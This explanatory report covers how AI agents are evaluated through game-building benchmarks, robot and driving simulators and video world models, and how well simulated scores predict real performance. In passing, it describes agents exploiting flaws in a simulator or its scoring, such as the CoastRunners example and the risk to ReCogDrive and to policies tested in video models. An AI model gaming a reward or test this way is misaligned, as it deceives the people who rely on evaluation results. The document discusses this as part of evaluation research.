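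Automatic tests can also have gaps. La and colleagues made 567 deliberately broken copies of their reference solutions, and the tests rejected 97% of them. That figure is optimistic, because the researchers had used the same copies to improve the tests. In one copy that passed the tests, computer-controlled characters stopped appearing after the first wave. The test checked that the timer was running at the start of the match but did not wait for the second wave.

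GameEngineBench instructed agents not to run the editor or any tests, so their only feedback was the compiler's messages. It therefore measures how well a model can program without seeing the game run, and its scores aren't comparable with GameDevBench's.

### Building a whole game

A game can fail even if each feature works separately. *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on building 140 complete two-dimensional games in Godot, across 15 families, including platform games, card games and visual novels. One brief describes a dark-fantasy battle in which a small squad fights a larger force on a grid.

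These games have different controls and goals, so one fixed test wouldn't work for all of them. The agent therefore submits up to ten recordings of mouse and keyboard input along with its game. The test software starts a fresh copy of the game for each recording, replays the input and captures the screen. GPT-5.5 then looks at two frames per second and scores them against a list of requirements that the agent hasn't seen. For the battle game, one requirement is that the player can select a soldier, see where it may go and move it there.

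The total score is

score = B × (0.15M + 0.35D + 0.15V + 0.35A)

B is 1 if the game starts and at least one recording is usable, and 0 otherwise. M is the score for mechanics, D for depth of content, V for how clearly the player can see what is happening, and A for art and presentation. Under these weights, a game with perfect mechanics and nothing else would score 15%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest total at 41.46%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 39.49%. Opus scored 55% for mechanics but 37% for art and presentation.

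Using recordings has two drawbacks. The agent chooses what to show, and a recording can start in the middle of a battle, so a high score doesn't prove that a player could reach that point from the title screen. A working game can also score zero if the agent omits the recordings. One model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored zero on five tasks for this reason.

The judge adds some uncertainty. In a small comparison on three families of games, its scores averaged 26.0 points, while people's averaged 22.7. Its scores were most inflated for idle games, in which progress continues with little input. They barely changed when it judged the same recordings again, but they could still be consistently too high.

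Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Code to Playable Systems*, use a tester that plays the finished game from beginning to end. Their benchmark has 50 games on five engines, including Unity and Unreal. Each game must provide a way to read its current state, such as how many charges the player has left. The tester sends real key presses and compares the readings with the screen, the game's log or other values, so a game that reports false values should fail.

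Nearly all the projects built and started, but the tester could reach the ending in only 16% of runs. Engineers working with coding agents had made a version of each game that could be played to the end. They spent 6 to 14 hours on each game, while the agents being tested had one hour. Still, about nine in ten runs ended before the hour was up, usually because the agent treated the game as finished.

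Dong and colleagues instructed three models to test their games more thoroughly by playing through each requirement, repairing what failed and replaying the parts that the repair might have broken. On 15 difficult games, the models' scores rose by 14 to 24 points out of 90.

The choice of engine also affected the ranking. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenAI's Codex harness came second of seven combinations on Roblox Studio and last on Unreal. A score from one engine is therefore weak evidence of general skill at making games.

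### Whether the game is any good

A game can meet every requirement and still be dull. GameCraft-Bench and Dong and colleagues' benchmark both leave enjoyment out.

*AAAWorld* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had 63 people play 979 browser games that agents had modelled on commercial ones, and rate how close each came to the quality of the original. An agent also tested every game against a 41-item checklist. The games averaged 84.8 out of 100 on the checklist but 39.9 from the players. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.17, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Among games that scored at least 80 on the checklist, the correlation was 0.03. The checklist could identify broken games but was almost no help in predicting which of the working ones people preferred.

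Players liked games slightly less after they were revised according to the checklist. GPT-6 Astra revised 15 games three times in each of two harnesses. When it received the checklist results, the checklist score rose by an average of 4.0 points and the players' rating fell by 3.4. When it received players' ratings and comments instead, their rating rose by 5.1 points. Some players rated games they had helped to improve. Excluding those players reduced the advantage of player feedback over the checklist but didn't eliminate it. Half of the play sessions lasted 73 seconds or less, so the ratings measure first impressions, not whether a game stays interesting.

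Other automatic judges' scores match human scores much more closely. *GameAnything* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 across 40 games between human scores and those of a judge that combines replays with its own playtesting. But the people scored the same evidence as the judge, using the same criteria. The agreement therefore shows that the judge can apply the criteria, which is easier than predicting what players will like.

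The method of checking can change which model ranks higher. In *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol in 76.5% of comparisons based on source code and 61.0% of those based on playtests, but in only 12.9% of those based on replayed scenarios.

A judge can also be trained on human ratings, as *AAAWorld* did with its players' ratings. On new games, the trained reviewer's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 7.5 points, compared with 24.8 for GPT-6 Astra without such training. But the two ranked the games about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.383 and 0.381. The training mostly taught the reviewer how low people's ratings were, and did little to improve its predictions of which games they preferred.

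## What a result in simulation says about performance outside it

Testers usually want a simulated result to predict something beyond the simulation. They may want to know whether robots or cars rank in the same order in a simulator as in the real world, which researchers can check by running the same systems in both. A separate question is whether skill in games goes with skill at other work, such as maths or coding. To study that, researchers compare game scores with scores on other tests, or train a model on games and test whether its other abilities change.

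### How simulators differ from reality

Small errors in simulated physics can make a robot fail a task. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents SIMPLER, a set of simulated tabletop tasks modelled on real robot experiments. When the researchers gave the simulated arm the real controller's settings for stiffness and damping, it strayed from the real arm's path and missed a drinks can. After they tuned the two settings to match recorded movements, the arm picked up the can when given the same commands.

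The appearance of simulated images also affects results. In robotics, a policy is usually a neural network that turns camera images into movements. A policy called Octo-Base never succeeded when the simulated arm had its original surface colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the retouched versions. To check this sensitivity on the real arm, the researchers wrapped it in gift paper. Octo-Base's performance fell more than that of RT-1-X, a policy that the changes in simulation had also affected less.

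Other people are difficult to simulate. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes how designers of driving simulators must choose between replaying recorded traffic and controlling it with a program. Recorded traffic moves realistically but doesn't react to the car under test, so if that car brakes unexpectedly, a replayed car behind it may hit it. Traffic controlled by a program does react, but may not drive as people do.

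Testing rare events is one of the best reasons to use a simulator. *BranchDrive* (2026) notes that a simulator can stage a dangerous situation without putting road users at risk. But it can stage only situations that someone has recorded, designed or written a program to generate. A car may drive through thousands of simulated junctions without encountering, for example, a mattress that has fallen off a lorry.

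### Measuring agreement

A simulator that ranks policies in the order of their real-world performance can help a developer choose between them, even if it doesn't predict their exact success rates.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a real robot. It tests five vision-language-action models, which turn images and a written instruction into movements: π0 (A), π0-FAST (B), π0.5 (C), GR00T N1.6 (D) and GR00T N1.7 (E). These are the results when the researchers changed visual conditions such as lighting and blur:

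| Test | Order, best first | Wrongly ordered pairs | Rank correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | E, C, A, D, B | – | – | – |
| SIMPLER | E, D, C, A, B | 2 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.102 |
| REALM | C, E, B, A, D | 3 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.046 |
| VLA-Arena | C, B, A, E, D | 5 of 10 | 0.0 | 0.188 |

Five policies form ten pairs. REALM ranks C above E, B above A and B above D, but all three orders were reversed on the real robot. VLA-Arena gets five pairs wrong, the number expected from random guessing.

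Spearman's rank correlation compares the positions instead of the pairs. If d is the difference between a policy's two positions and n is the number of policies,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In REALM, the two rankings differ by one place for four policies and by two places for B, so Σd² = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. The value of ρ ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match.

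Neither method accounts for how serious a mistake is. SIMPLER's developers therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate among the wrongly ordered pairs that include that policy, then averages these differences over all policies. Suppose three policies succeed 70%, 50% and 45% of the time on a real robot. A simulator that swaps only the last two has an MMRV of (0 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.033. Swapping only the first two gives (0.20 + 0.20 + 0) / 3 = 0.133. In the table, SIMPLER makes fewer mistakes than REALM, but they are more serious, because it ranks D above a policy that did much better in reality.

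Many studies also report Pearson's r, which measures how closely simulated and real success rates fit a straight line. Its value depends heavily on which policies the researchers choose. If some are very poor and others excellent, r can be high even though the simulator can't separate the best two.

The policies' real-world ranking is uncertain too. Each policy had five real attempts at each of nine tasks, or 45 in all. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 45), or about 7.5 percentage points, so chance could easily change the order of two policies with similar success rates.

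### SIMPLER and its successors

SIMPLER's first results were encouraging. Across three groups of tasks and six policies, its average r was 0.924 and its MMRV was 0.056. A less demanding method, which measures how closely a policy's movements match recorded ones, had an r of only 0.308.

Later tests of SIMPLER were less favourable. *AutoEval* (2025) found that it predicted some results well but was badly wrong about others. When the task was to put an aubergine in a sink, the policy Open-π0 did very poorly in SIMPLER but often succeeded on the real robot. In the 2026 comparison, SIMPLER's rank correlation averaged 0.40 across three kinds of change, compared with 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM across four.

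Jain, Zhang and colleagues point out in *POLARIS* that SIMPLER works only with a still camera, because it places a photograph of the real room behind its simulated objects. Most recent policies also use a camera on the robot's moving wrist. POLARIS turns a two-to-five-minute video scan into a three-dimensional scene that the software can draw from any angle, while a conventional simulator computes the physics. Creating a scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work.

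Across 600 real runs and 93,000 simulated ones, POLARIS had an average correlation (r) of 0.83 between simulated and real performance. Its scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with those of RoboArena, a benchmark that uses real robots. To get this agreement, Jain and colleagues first gave the policies a little training on simulated images, so the network tested in the simulator was slightly different from the one on the real robot.

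A little training in the simulator also raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875, probably because it removed differences in how well the policies handled simulated images. With too much training, a policy could learn fixed movements for the simulated tasks and appear more capable than it is.

A good simulator should also show which changes most reduce a robot's success in the real world. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects reduced success most, followed by changes in layout. REALM showed the same pattern, but in VLA-Arena changes in layout reduced success most. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena might therefore have focused on layout when unfamiliar objects were the larger problem.

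### Homes and roads

*VirtualEnv* (Swain, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes four simulators of homes: AI2-THOR, where agents find and handle objects in rooms; VirtualHome, which focuses on planning chores; Habitat, designed for fast navigation tests; and OmniGibson, which has more detailed physics. The paper's own platform uses Unreal Engine 5 and adds offices, shops and streets.

In a survey of 31 people, VirtualEnv looked more realistic than the other platforms. This doesn't establish that an agent that succeeds there would also succeed in a real building. Agents in VirtualEnv use commands such as "walk to" and "open", so a test can show that an agent knows which cupboard to open but not that a robot could grip the handle.

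Open-loop driving tests compare a car's planned path with a recorded drive, which the car's choices cannot change. In closed-loop tests, each choice affects what the car sees next. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that older open-loop scores had almost no correlation with closed-loop results, so a car that closely imitates recorded drives may still handle its own mistakes badly.

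*Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) compares scores in simulation with driving in a real car. It tests two versions of a driving system called ReCogDrive, one trained to imitate recorded driving and one that was also trained by reinforcement learning, with the simulator's score as the reward. The extra training raised that score from 0.861 to 0.904, but the system might have learned to exploit flaws in the simulator, as the boat-racing agent in CoastRunners exploited the game's scoring. The researchers then drove both versions in the car along a 144-metre route, in six pairs of runs.

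In all six pairs, the second version got further before a person had to intervene, averaging 51.6 metres instead of 41.2. If the two were equally good, it would have a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six. The simulator therefore ranked the two versions correctly, at least on this route. But although a score of 0.904 sounds close to perfect, the car still needed help about a third of the way along. Neither version had trained on data from that car, which may explain much of the gap between the score and the car's performance.

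### Worlds made by a video model

In a conventional simulator, someone has to build the objects and set the physics. A video model can generate a world without this work, producing each new image from the earlier images and the agent's latest action. Researchers call such a system a world model, a term they also use for the smaller networks in which Dreamer trained.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates a world from a written description. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report that it produces 24 frames a second and can keep a place's appearance consistent for up to about a minute. A tree should still be there if the agent turns away and looks back within that time, even though Genie 3 keeps no three-dimensional model of the scene. It also has no list of variables such as the agent's position or number of coins, so a person or another model has to judge success from the pictures.

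DeepMind tested SIMA 2, its Gemini-based game-playing agent, in realistic cities and landscapes generated by Genie 3. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that the agent could walk to places of interest, although it had trained only in games and research environments. This is encouraging, but the report gives examples rather than success rates. DeepMind suggests that such skills may eventually extend to real robots, but walking through a generated environment can't establish that.

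Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, provide stronger evidence. They trained Veo 2, a video model, further on robot recordings so that it could predict the results of an arm's movements. A test then works like this:

1. The video model starts with real images from the robot's four cameras.
2. The policy reads the images and an instruction and chooses its next movements.
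3. The video model generates what all four cameras would see.
4. The policy reads those images and chooses again, until eight seconds have passed.
5. A person watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

The researchers used generated tests to predict how well eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy would perform on five tasks, then checked the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The tests ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

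The researchers also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects, toys or backgrounds to the starting picture, then recreated the scenes with real props. For the best policy, the generated tests correctly predicted that a new object to handle would reduce performance most, followed by a new background. Editing pictures is also a safe way to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The policy behaved in the same unsafe ways when the researchers set up the scenes with props.

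### Errors in generated worlds

Generated worlds can break the rules of physics. In one of the Veo videos, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025) mentions people in Genie 3 who seemed to walk backwards. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say Genie 3's worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, while TechSpot reports that they deteriorate quickly after about one. Either is too short for a household task that takes an hour.

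The most harmful error for a tester is what *ProWorld* (2026) calls an interaction hallucination. The gripper misses an object, but the generated video shows the robot lifting it. *GroundedDream* (2026) explains that a video model trained mostly on successful recordings may not have learned to depict failure. Two such models overestimated success, especially for weak policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike.

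Automatic judges can add to the problem. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that they tended to give higher scores than people do. GPT-4o gave high scores to videos in which almost nothing moved.

A policy can also fail for the wrong reason in a world generated by a video model. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran five policies in seven video models and in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots. The best video model had an average correlation of 0.597 with RoboTwin's success rates, compared with 0.942 for a second set of runs in RoboTwin itself. The same video model barely predicted the stage at which each policy would fail, with a correlation of 0.052.

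In a block-sorting task, one policy failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of its runs in the RoboTwin simulator. The video model DreamDojo showed that failure in only 6% of runs, and showed the policy failing to place a block in 46%. The video models also missed sudden changes in difficulty. Turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate in RoboTwin from 100% to 0%, but four of the seven video models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Because these figures compare the video models with another simulator, they don't show how far the video models or RoboTwin were from reality.

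Other studies report much better agreement with real robots. ProWorld had a correlation of 0.95 with real success rates, and *PlayWorld* (2026) had 0.877. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, using a video model that also learned from failures. But that model received the whole sequence of movements each policy had chosen, so the policies never had to react to the generated images, which removes one of the main ways small errors grow.

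The correlation between performance in simulation and outside it also depends on how researchers combine their results. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses a conventional simulator, pools the results of four methods on four tasks into 16 points because rankings of only four methods are unstable. Pooling gives more data, but the correlation can then be high simply because the same tasks are hard in the simulator and outside it. *WorldFailBench* compares policies within each task, which is a stricter test.

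Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 324,000 generated segments in *GigaWorld-1* and concluded that a video model's value as a test depends mainly on whether it keeps following the robot's actions over a long run. The most realistic video is therefore not necessarily the most useful. Even a well-checked model may be wrong about a new kind of policy. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that such a policy may reach situations the model wasn't trained on, or exploit one of its errors.

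### Game scores and other benchmarks

Language models that do well in games often do well on other tests. *lmgame-Bench* calculated rank correlations between models' scores in its games and on established benchmarks. Sokoban scores correlated strongly with scores in maths and coding, and scores in the courtroom game Ace Attorney correlated strongly with those on a language test. The researchers left out Super Mario Bros. because its scores varied too much from run to run.

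The pattern is plausible, since Sokoban requires planning many moves ahead and Ace Attorney involves reading a lot of dialogue. But the benchmark covered only 13 models, and a related paper, *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025), compares games with 20 other benchmarks. With so many comparisons and so few models, some strong correlations will appear by chance.

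A correlation between models' scores in a game and their scores on other tasks doesn't show that one skill causes the other. A company that spends more on training may get a model that is better at Sokoban, algebra and French, even if learning Sokoban does nothing to improve its French. Ouyang and colleagues likewise conclude from GameWorld that agents largely inherit the strengths of their underlying models. The correlation can still help predict how a new model will perform if it resembles those already tested, but it may not hold for a model trained specifically on Sokoban.

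### What training on games changes

Researchers have to compare a model before and after game training to find out whether the training improves its other skills. DeepMind did this with SIMA 2, which it built from Gemini Flash-Lite. Before the training, Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the tasks in ten game and research environments. The larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, so being good at maths and science had not made either model good at controlling a character.

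After training, SIMA 2 came close to human performance in these environments. It also completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories in Minecraft, a game left out of its training. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed only two types of task there. This suggests that some of what SIMA 2 learned carries over between games, though it also started with a much stronger language model than SIMA 1.

Its scores outside games fell. These are the changes relative to the original model's scores:

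| Test | After imitating human play | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (maths) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

A model that had scored 80 in maths would have dropped to about 60 after the first stage. Most users would notice that drop, though DeepMind calls the regression minor and emphasises how much of its reasoning ability the model retained.

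The SIMA 2 result shows that a model can become far better at games without becoming better at maths, coding or science. It doesn't rule out games helping with those subjects, because SIMA 2 learned mostly to turn pictures into key presses and mouse movements, and there is little reason to expect that to improve algebra. A fairer test would be to train one copy of a model on puzzle games and another on the same amount of other material, then give both the same maths problems.

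### Whether games measure general ability

The best evidence that game results reflect general ability comes from models that succeed in very different games. GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, finished Portal, solved almost all of ARC-AGI-3's hidden games using its developer's memory system, and had the highest balance among five models in a simulated vending business. One narrow skill probably couldn't explain all four results. Games also reveal weaknesses that tests with fixed questions don't. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 solved most of ARC-AGI-2's puzzles but did very badly on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to explore.

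SIMA 2 is the best evidence that a higher game score doesn't by itself show greater general ability. Its game scores rose from almost nothing to near-human level while its maths, coding and science scores fell. Anyone who judged the Gemini models without this game training by the same games would have badly underestimated them. ARC Prize says that a full score on its own games would not prove general intelligence.

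Most games have a clear goal, respond at once and let the player start again. Work outside games often lacks all three, although it can be easier in other ways. NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* quotes Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, as saying that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games." A real kitchen, for example, has no rules invented to make cooking difficult.

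A game score is better evidence of general ability when the model had no special training for the game and also does well in other kinds of games. It is stronger evidence about work that also has quick results and clear rules, such as fixing software that has good automatic tests, than about running a business, which has neither.

Language-model agents need paired tests like those robot researchers use, in which the same agent does the same job in simulation and in reality. Andon Labs' business tests come fairly close. GPT-6 Astra made a large profit in the simulated vending business, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, lost money on all five of its real online businesses. But the real businesses were of a different kind and ran for only about three days, so the difference in results may not be due to the simulation.
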